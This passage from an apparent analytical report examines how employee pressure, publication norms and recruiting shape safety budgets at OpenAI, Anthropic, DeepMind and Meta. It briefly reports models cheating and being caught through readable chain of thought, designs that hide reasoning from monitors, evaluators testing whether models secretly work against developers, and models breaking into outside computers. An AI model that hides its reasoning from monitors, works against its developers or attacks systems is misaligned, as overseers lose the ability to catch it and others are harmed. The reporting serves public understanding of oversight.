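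Employees also spent their own money. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the top donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and to groups supporting him. Their donations were at most a few percent of Brockman's gift, but they were a public record of how far he and his staff disagreed.

At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million. The group had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). This was a reversal, since *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (Marketplace, 2026) describes the second gift as already planned.

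Lovely credits the employees in his headline, but Brockman reportedly also had doubts about the group, so staff may have settled a question he was already unsure about. The word "distraction" fits either account, since it describes the argument's effect inside OpenAI without criticizing the group's aims. An executive who had no doubts, or who had less need of his researchers' goodwill after a summer of security incidents, might well have paid.

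The employees did not undo the Brockmans' first gift. Reuters reported on 21 October that Leading the Future was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races. The decision also did not free any money for research, because OpenAI has always said that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity.

### Two open letters

Staff can use an open letter to press several companies at once. On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Jan Leike resigned, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement that spring, signed by name.

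The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked frontier AI companies for four commitments:

1. not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by taking away vested pay;
2. to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
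3. to let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had largely met the letter's first request in May, when it released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. In its reply to the letter, it said that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline. It did not address the fourth request, which a company would find hardest to accept because it lets the employee decide when the other channels have failed. The four requests did not cover chips, staff positions or research time.

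*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement on automated AI research, had about a hundred times as many signatories as *A Right to Warn* had in 2024. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier companies. OpenAI's staff accounted for 394. No current OpenAI employee had been willing to sign *A Right to Warn* by name, but the company's chief research officer and chief scientist both signed the 2026 statement, which probably reassured more junior employees who wondered whether signing was safe.

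Companies could accept the larger letter more easily because its request was to the US government. A chief executive could agree that the world needed ways to control the pace of automated research and still not slow any of his own projects. The signatories also made no threat to leave, whereas nine tenths of OpenAI's staff had threatened to do so in November 2023. In September, after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing. By the end of that month, the government had obtained a voluntary safety accord from six technology companies but had not limited their pace.

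If the signatories got what they wanted, safety research would gain time, which may help it more than chips would. But that would take government action or an agreement between companies, and in the meantime the statement gave safety teams no claim on their employers' budgets.

### Who moved the companies' policies

OpenAI changed its position on state laws while employees were complaining about it. In the weeks after staff objected to the Illinois liability bill, the company withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. It suggested that SB 315, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could become the model for federal law. Curi adds that OpenAI later backed a California bill on independent audits at the last moment.

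The researchers and employees who told Curi that they had helped to bring this about have an obvious interest in saying so, but a critic also described OpenAI's researchers as influential. A source close to the Trump administration complained that OpenAI no longer led on policy and that its researchers had "neutered" it. Someone who wants fewer rules has little reason to flatter the people asking for more, although the complaint may also have been meant to embarrass OpenAI's leaders. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

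Executives also had other reasons to change their positions. Sources close to the companies told Curi that leaders were adapting to a public backlash and to safety incidents, and that they tried to shape regulation once they saw some of it as inevitable. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company debates a lot internally but bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. The Illinois switch fits the employees' account best because it came before the attack on Hugging Face in July. The California endorsement came later, when OpenAI was under pressure from nearly everyone.

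Even the super PAC Leading the Future softened its position. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after the bill passed, and the super PAC supported the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against its sponsor. Transformer thought this matched OpenAI's shift, but a campaign group risks little by backing a law that has already passed, and the super PAC kept funding candidates who opposed strict rules.

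Curi reports that researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a clash with senior officials earlier in the year. She does not say what they objected to or whether the terms changed. She also reports that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed letters at critical points in their companies' dealings with the government. She argues more broadly that any deal a company makes with the government or a rival now has to be acceptable to its leading scientists.

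A veto over a military contract would be real power over policy, but it is a poor way to get a bigger safety budget. Staff can block a deal by refusing to cooperate, but to get chips for safety research they need an executive to take them from something else.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, just after news of Brockman's reversal broke, OpenAI said it had dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had been outspoken. In September Balesni had posted that he thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so.

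Much of their work concerned chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI researchers had used to catch models cheating. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper that urged companies to keep this reasoning readable, and its co-authors included Wang and people from several frontier companies. By the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning.

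Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal inside OpenAI. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and had permission to talk to Greenblatt, to whom he sent a version without company secrets.

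Korbak was meanwhile OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help. Korbak says he argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. Managers wanted to be sure that outsiders could not see OpenAI's intellectual property.

On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff questioned several employees, including the three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

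OpenAI said it parted ways with the three researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told CBS News that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Korbak says managers told him he had broken trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. He and Balesni say leaders also cited the disappearing messages. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason.

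Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself but did not say publicly what the problem was. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being a source for The Information.

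The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter on 9 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that OpenAI had been making up its policies on outside investigators as it went along, and that colleagues could no longer tell what might get them dismissed. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, and set clear rules on how staff may work with safety organisations. Balesni went further on X, saying he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

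OpenAI's research leaders replied within hours. They stood by the decision and wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to the full statement in Financial Express. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that keeping models open to monitoring required a commitment from the whole industry, and said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. They did not describe the further breach, explaining that they generally keep employment matters private, and they gave no rules for contact with outside safety groups.

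Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. A company searching for a leak has good reason to worry about self-deleting messages, because they remove evidence of who did or didn't leak. But people also have good reason to use them when discussing sensitive subjects, and Korbak called the practice basic security. OpenAI's account would be much stronger if the investigation had traced a particular secret to one of the three, and the researchers' account would be much stronger if other employees had talked to outside experts in the same way and kept their jobs. OpenAI has released nothing that shows whether either happened.

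OpenAI's history made many people suspicious. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreement with the letter's requests is weak evidence that it was sincere, since it would have said the same whether or not it meant it, and that only clear rules and its later treatment of critics could restore trust.

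The dismissals' effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who was right. Korbak said former colleagues were telling him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. thezvi observed that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals, whereas Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic had backed him publicly within days. In Granovetter's terms, a dismissal for unclear reasons raises everyone's threshold for speaking out. The dismissals also removed three people with very low thresholds. Wang had coined "pacing" in the sense the July petition made popular, and Balesni had pushed for the agreement on monitoring.

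Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight existed. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers.

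The three researchers and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, regard these terms as a retreat from Altman's September promise of employee-like access. The assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack, and the company limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Wang had already worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An employee who wants to pass on a concern through an assessor therefore still depends partly on OpenAI's consent.

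### What staff pressure has won

| Kind of gain | What staff won, or helped to win | What weakens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Political spending | Brockman dropped a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future | The first gift stands, and he reportedly had doubts of his own |
| Policy positions | OpenAI distanced itself from the super PAC, dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and backed stronger state laws | Executives were also responding to public opinion and, later, to safety incidents |
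| Permission to speak | Loose rules on posting in public, which Curi counts among elite researchers' perks | After the dismissals, staff reportedly became afraid to talk to outside safety groups |
| Research resources | Nothing reported | OpenAI also lost three safety researchers in October |

There are no publicly known examples for the last row. The closest is OpenAI's promise to give Apollo and Transluce the computing power they need for their tests. But the assessors will mostly be checking existing models and safeguards, and OpenAI presented the arrangement as part of its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The promise adds nothing to the budget of the company's own long-horizon researchers.

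Chips are harder to win through staff protest because colleagues would have to give them up. No researcher at OpenAI lost anything when Brockman kept his $25 million, so people who disagreed about almost everything else could object to the gift together. If safety researchers asked for another 5 percent of the company's compute, it would come out of the projects of capability researchers, whose support makes a staff protest hard to ignore. Some of them would probably still agree, but the request would get far less support on Slack.

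## Freedom to publish, choice of projects and the company's name among recruits

A company may leave its researchers alone even if none of them protest, because interfering would make it harder to hire others. Universities let scientists publish their findings and largely choose what to study. A company that does the same can attract people it could not otherwise hire, and sometimes pays them less, as Stern found among biologists. If it then starts blocking papers or cancelling projects, some of those people will go elsewhere. This pressure works slowly, because the effect on hiring comes a year or two later.

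Customs of this kind are norms. Researchers expect the company to keep to them, but usually no contract obliges it to.

### What a broken norm costs

A breach costs a company hires only if recruits hear about it, mind it and have somewhere else to go. Suppose a company wants to hire N researchers a year. Let h be the fraction who hear of the breach, m the fraction of those who mind enough to refuse the job, and e the fraction of those who have an acceptable offer elsewhere. Let d be what the company loses each time it has to settle for its second choice. The breach then costs

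L = N × h × m × e × d

a year. With 100 hires, h = 0.5, m = 0.3 and e = 0.6, the company loses 9 recruits. If d is 2 million dollars, that comes to 18 million a year, or 54 million if its reputation takes three years to recover. It will keep the norm if breaking it would bring in less than that. These numbers are illustrative.

Because the fractions multiply, one low fraction is enough to remove most of the protection. If only one recruit in ten hears of the breach, the three-year cost falls from 54 million to about 11 million. The formula treats the fractions as independent, which probably understates the loss, since the people who care most about publishing are the most likely to ask about it in an interview.

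Recruits can easily see that a company has closed a well-known laboratory, but they can't see that a manager stopped a paper, and they almost never learn that a team asked for chips and didn't get them. Reputation should therefore protect the right to publish better than it protects access to compute, though it shouldn't protect either very well until somebody talks to a reporter.

The share of researchers who could go elsewhere depends on what rival companies do. If one company restricts publication, its recruits can choose another, but if all of them do, a researcher who wants to work with frontier models and publish freely has nowhere to do both. Start-ups only partly solve this problem. Fortune (2026), reporting on researchers who left Thinking Machines for OpenAI, noted that the newer laboratories lack vast computing clusters, though a former OpenAI researcher thought money had more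 to do with the departures.

A company's reputation for safety can attract recruits who don't work on safety. Jacob Coxon, who joined Anthropic partly for its safety reputation, worked on pretraining. A safety team that publishes well can therefore help a company hire the people who build its models, which gives the company a commercial reason to pay for research that no product needs. But this benefit comes from work that recruits have heard of, so an obscure project that may take five years to produce a paper does little for hiring until the paper appears.

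### Norms at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. It does publish a great deal about safety, as Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* acknowledges, though the article is mostly about the company's critics. Some of those critics are researchers who complain that Anthropic released a powerful model that refuses to answer questions about AI research. Anthropic's publication policy is close to ideal for safety researchers, because the company is willing to release the work they want to publish.

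Anthropic also employs people to publish findings that an AI company might prefer to keep quiet. The job of Deep Ganguli's societal impacts team is to study how AI changes society and report "inconvenient truths" to the public as well as to Anthropic's leaders. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Queste nove persone proteggono il mondo dall'IA* found no direct equivalent at OpenAI or Meta. The team had nine members when the company had more than 2,000 employees. Ganguli joined at the urging of his friend Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, so the team has had an ally near the top from the start.

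Open disagreement seems to be common at Anthropic, at least on some subjects. Employees keep "notebooks", Slack channels where they post their thoughts for colleagues. Amol Avasarala, the company's head of growth, said on a podcast that someone disliked a remark Dario Amodei had made at a staff meeting, said so in Amodei's notebook and set off a long debate. Gupta reports in *‘Argue with Dario’* that Avasarala said such challenges are encouraged. Avasarala was describing his own employer, however, to an audience that included possible recruits.

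Staff kept some of their most serious doubts within smaller groups. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said what they had all been saying, and another wrote that he "took the group chat public". Isaac and Conger saw the messages and reported them in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. Staff who felt free to criticise a remark by their chief executive were evidently more careful about accusing their company of endangering everyone.

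Anthropic depends more than most companies on its reputation among safety researchers, because it recruited most of its early employees from that community. Part of the community has now turned against it. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI and helped to found a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports his remark along with the company's reply that it remains true to its vision of putting safety and people at the center. Adler's acquaintances are not a random sample, but researchers who agree with them would probably turn down a job at Anthropic even if it let them publish freely.

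OpenAI's 2018 charter said that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing over time, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. A researcher who joined after that could not say the company had misled her when it stopped describing how it trained its largest models, but she could fairly complain if it held back safety research, because the charter had promised more of that.

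OpenAI has been less generous about choice of projects, as when it refused Jerry Tworek's requests for compute. It had been one of the most tolerant companies in the industry towards open disagreement, and its researchers criticised it on X under their own names, but the dismissals of October 2026 made the limits of that tolerance uncertain.

Google DeepMind had the strongest academic tradition of the three. A former insider told the European start-up news site Sifted that the early premise had been "you'd only be researching, it wouldn't be about making money". In 2022 the laboratory produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Microsoft or Stanford. It chose large scientific problems, called "grand challenges", and gave each a dedicated team. The best-known result was AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins and won Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's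 chief executive, and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

By July 2026 DeepMind had moved most of AlphaFold's authors to other work, much of it built around Gemini. Jumper had joined a group trying to improve Google's coding tools before announcing that he was leaving for Anthropic, where two AlphaFold colleagues would join him. Nearly a quarter of the original papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Pushmeet Kohli, who runs DeepMind's science research, confirmed to the Financial Times that the strategy of grand challenges "has evolved", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

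The departures look like a response to a broken norm, but DeepMind may simply have been closing a finished project. AlphaFold had largely done what DeepMind built it to do, and scientists elsewhere were already extending it, as Randolph points out in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. A laboratory has to close finished projects to make room for new ones. Jumper's case fits the broken-norm explanation better than most, because the company had put a Nobel laureate in protein science on coding tools, though his pay at Anthropic may explain his move just as well. AlphaFold also wasn't safety research. Interpretability and the supervision of superhuman systems have no comparable end point, so an executive can't justify closing that work by saying it is finished.

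DeepMind researchers can disagree openly, but one who did so for months achieved little. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner describes challenging Hassabis in an internal channel over Google's decision to drop its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. Many colleagues shared his disappointment. In 2026 he wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms that would limit military use, and Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never answered him. Google then signed an agreement with the Pentagon without announcing it internally, and Turner learned of it from a group chat. He had also tried to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to take a stand, because he thought Dean was too valuable for Google to lose.

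Google's British contracts had contained a clause that forbade some DeepMind staff to criticise the company for life. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, mentioned the clause to the BBC. Andreas Kirsch, a senior scientist who had also just resigned, posted the clause's text on X the same day. Current staff checked their contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion, where some posted an emoji reading "1984".

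Nine days later an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November the company said it had recently removed the part that applied after employment from its terms for new hires. It did not change existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

So people who could still turn the job down got a better contract, while those who had already signed got an assurance. Google's concern for its name among recruits could explain the difference, but so could convenience, since a template is easier to change than thousands of signed agreements. "Recently" may also mean that Google changed the template before anyone protested. Either way, staff gained some freedom to speak, but safety research did not get more chips or posts.

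### DeepMind's stricter publication review

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it much harder to publish research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT.

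That history is the best argument for the new rules. Google published the most valuable idea in the field, and a smaller rival then used it to build a product that threatened Google's search business. A six-month delay is also mild by academic standards, since many journals take longer to review a paper.

Two of the blocked papers are harder to defend as trade secrets. One reportedly showed Gemini to be less capable or less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. The other revealed weaknesses in ChatGPT, and DeepMind feared publishing it would look like a hostile attack on a competitor. A person close to the company replied that it does not block security research and follows a policy of responsible disclosure, which gives developers time to fix a flaw before it becomes public, according to El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*. That policy would justify delaying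 the ChatGPT paper, but not the one comparing Gemini with GPT-4. Google said it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

Long-horizon safety research seems to have suffered less than work on building models. The day after the story appeared, DeepMind published a paper of about 145 pages on its approach to making AGI safe. Such a paper gives rivals little that would help them win customers. The company had an obvious motive to stop a safety paper only when the result made one of its products look bad, as the comparison with GPT-4 did. Papers with results like that are among those outsiders most need.

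DeepMind's breach met only some of the conditions under which a breach would harm the company. Seven scientists made it public by talking to a reporter. The researchers clearly minded. One said that being unable to publish ends a research career, another said this was not what they had signed up for, and several left. But a researcher who wanted to publish new training methods would have found OpenAI and Anthropic just as closed, and Meta was about to become more closed. No report shows that DeepMind relaxed the rules afterwards. Figures on how many candidates turned DeepMind down before and after April 2025 would show whether the rules hurt its recruiting, but Google hasn't released any.

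### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing economic research with negative findings, such as evidence on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees had reportedly quit over it, including the economist Tom Cunningham, whose parting message described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that he later joined METR.

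OpenAI answered that its economists do rigorous work that helps the public and policymakers understand how AI affects the economy, and that it had expanded the team. Jason Kwon told staff that the company should also build solutions to the problems it studied, because it was responsible for putting AI into the world. His position has some merit, since a company that published a forecast of mass unemployment and did nothing about it would also deserve criticism. But he didn't address Cunningham's complaint, which was about whether OpenAI would let anyone publish such a finding.

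OpenAI has since published some results that are awkward for it, which suggests that it does not suppress all such findings. In August 2026 it released a report on how businesses use its products, in which Fortune (2026) found no correlation between a firm's use of AI and its revenue per employee. The report also showed that total use by businesses had stopped growing between October and December 2025. However, Fortune thought OpenAI had buried both results, and neither concerns job losses, the subject in dispute. A list of the studies the economists proposed, with the date on which managers approved or refused each one, would settle the matter.

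If Cunningham had left quietly, almost nobody outside the company could have seen the problem, because outsiders rarely hear about unpublished studies. He had other places to work, since economists can do useful work on AI without a frontier company's chips. Many safety researchers can't, which makes them slower to leave over a blocked paper.

### FAIR and Yann LeCun

Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory, FAIR, is the clearest recent example of a company protecting long-term research under a famous leader. It was not a safety laboratory, and its founder, Yann LeCun, has long dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity. LeCun, a professor at New York University, had helped to invent the neural networks that computers use to recognise images. Mark Zuckerberg hired him in December 2013 to set up the laboratory and let him keep his university post. Facebook, as Meta was then called,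 was an unlikely place for academics to work, but LeCun's reputation and a promise of open research helped it compete with Google for them.

FAIR's researchers published most of their work and released much of their code, including PyTorch, which became the standard software for building neural networks. LeCun ran the laboratory for five years and then spent seven as Meta's chief AI scientist. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He argued that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence, and Meta kept funding research into alternatives while its rivals concentrated almost entirely on such models.

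FAIR lost this protection in 2025. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, left in the spring, soon after Meta's new language model, Llama 4, disappointed developers. Zuckerberg then built his superintelligence laboratory around Alexandr Wang, and LeCun began reporting to Wang. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, at FAIR and in product and infrastructure teams, but spared the new group of highly paid recruits. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to make a decision. The Information reported that Meta had also begun to require an extra review before FAIR could publish. In November LeCun announced that he would leave to start a company pursuing his own approach, with Meta as a partner.

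LeCun's scientific standing was as high in 2025 as it had ever been, but Meta's needs had changed. It wanted a competitive language model quickly, and he had spent years saying that such models were a dead end. Meta's enormous pay offers also let it recruit people who cared less about publishing, so it stood to lose less by damaging FAIR's name. In the formula, these offers had reduced both m and d.

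An advocate for long-horizon safety research would start from a weaker position than LeCun did. Meta cut FAIR even though the lab had given it PyTorch and a decade of good recruits.

### Bell Labs and the retreat from corporate science

Twelve years is short compared with the record of Bell Telephone Laboratories, which the American telephone company AT&T and its manufacturing arm set up in 1925. Its scientists invented the transistor, the small electronic switch used to build computer chips, and Claude Shannon founded information theory there. Managers gave the best researchers great freedom to choose their problems. Two of them, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, were working with a radio antenna when they found the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, a discovery that later won them a Nobel Prize.

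AT&T paid for this freedom with income from its monopoly, which covered most of the country's telephone service. Local Bell companies paid it a share of their revenue, part of which supported research, and regulators let telephone charges cover the cost. Secrecy would have gained AT&T little, because no competitor could use a Bell Labs paper to take its customers, and a 1956 legal settlement required it to license its patents anyway.

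Even Bell Labs delayed publication when money was at stake. Its scientists demonstrated the transistor to colleagues in December 1947, but the company didn't announce it publicly until the end of June 1948, after its lawyers had prepared the patents. The delay was about as long as DeepMind's embargo.

The government broke up AT&T's monopoly in 1984. AT&T kept Bell Labs until 1996, then spun off most of it with its equipment business as Lucent, which had to compete for every sale and shrank after the technology crash of 2001. Lucent's successor ended basic physics research there in 2008. The laboratory's freedom had lasted nearly sixty years under the monopoly but declined within about twenty-five years of competition arriving, although its name was still among the most admired in science.

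Bell Labs could have been a special case. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, studied large American companies more broadly from 1980 to 2006, combining their accounts with data on their scientific papers, patents and acquisitions. To estimate what science was worth to its owner, they compared otherwise similar companies and measured how much more investors valued those with more papers or more patents, and how much more buyers paid to acquire them.

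The working paper *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015) found that company scientists published less over time in a range of industries. Investors and buyers also came to pay less for a company's scientific research, while the value they put on its patents held steady. The evidence did not support the explanation that companies were doing as much science as before and publishing less of it, or that science had become less useful to inventors, and company patents continued to draw on published science. Large firms seemed to value "the golden eggs of science", meaning patents, but not the research that produced them.

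They linked the retreat to globalisation and to companies' narrower range of business. A company with many products can probably use a surprising discovery somewhere, while one with few will more often see its rivals profit from it. Foreign competition also reduces the profits that fund long-term research. The study found associations and doesn't prove that either factor caused the decline. Olivier Chatain, an editor of the journal that published it, praised it mainly for establishing the facts that a theory would have to explain.

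AI seemed for a while to be an exception. The study's data end in 2006, and in the following decade Google and Facebook paid for open research on a scale similar to that of Bell Labs. They could afford it for a similar reason, since their advertising profits were large and no rival threatened them. Within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, DeepMind had imposed its embargo and Meta had cut FAIR.

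Safety research is hard to justify to investors of the kind that Arora and colleagues studied. Much of its benefit goes to the public and to competitors, who can use the papers for free to build safer models, and it produces few patents that would raise a company's price. Looking good to recruits is therefore one of the few commercial reasons for a company to fund long-horizon safety research.

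## The computing power and staff moved to safety work in 2026

Recruits can also tell a company's rivals why they chose it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. When recruits accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and he says those companies nearly always take more interest in it once a few recruits have done so. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates name the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression.

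In the essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more staff to safety work and delaying the training of its next model. OpenAI and Anthropic had been moving chips and people to safety work since the summer. Researchers had pressed both companies all year, but both had also discovered that their models were breaking into other organisations' computers.

### Safety's share of compute

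Anthropic has published the most precise figure, estimating that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. The compute total excludes the chips that serve customers. The estimate appeared on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where Anthropic also proposed tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute.

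Five days earlier, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. Effort is not the same as compute, and 6 percent of a very large total is still a lot of compute. As a guess, if half of Anthropic's $7.33 billion computing bill for 2025 went to research, 6 percent would be about $220 million, and each extra percentage point would cost about $37 million. In the bargaining example above, the company would give up at most $8 million in compute to keep one researcher, so five researchers acting together could win one more percentage point.

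Several reports confused the 6 percent figure for safety work with another figure in the same post. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that research driven by AI systems took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute that week. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* could be read to mean that safety took 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring".

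EconoTimes is probably right that Anthropic discussed two possible controls, a compute reserve for safety work and a limit on the share available to AI research agents, and each would need its own measurement. If so, AI systems doing research used about twice as much compute as all safety work, though an agent working on safety might count towards both totals.

Anthropic described its figures as conservative and compute as an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The sample covers a single week, which began around the time of the attack on Hugging Face and ended the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The 6 percent is therefore a baseline and can't show whether the transfers of August and November raised safety's share.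 Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and a later sample could show whether they did.

OpenAI's figure is larger but harder to interpret. In September Mark Chen reportedly said the company was shifting 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety work. If he meant all of OpenAI's compute, and research takes half of it, that would be 10 to 20 percent of research compute. If he meant research compute alone, the shift would be about as large as Anthropic's entire safety share. The figure also covers only the compute being shifted, so it doesn't show how much safety work received in total.

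Even 5 percent could be a lot of compute. Under the growth assumed earlier for the 2023 pledge, 5 percent of OpenAI's compute in late 2026 would be twice as much as 20 percent of its July 2023 capacity. Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have published the share of their compute that goes to safety.

Outside researchers have asked for far more. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton helped invent the methods behind today's models. Anthropic's share would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third. The comparison is rough, because a budget includes salaries as well as chips, and Anthropic may not have counted some work on ethical use. On the illustrative figures above, the increase would cost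 about $1 billion a year, so more than 120 researchers would have to threaten to leave together to win it.

### Engineers, researchers and six weeks

In August, Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Customers care about all three, and none is long-term safety research.

The transfers Amodei announced in November affected people who were harder to spare. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and inference (running finished models). It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Both groups were assigned to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

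These are large numbers for the field. Olson estimates that four companies have 373 safety staff in total, which leaves only about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. The new arrivals won't all be safety researchers, but people who have trained frontier models know things that most safety researchers don't. The company also lost their work on its next model.

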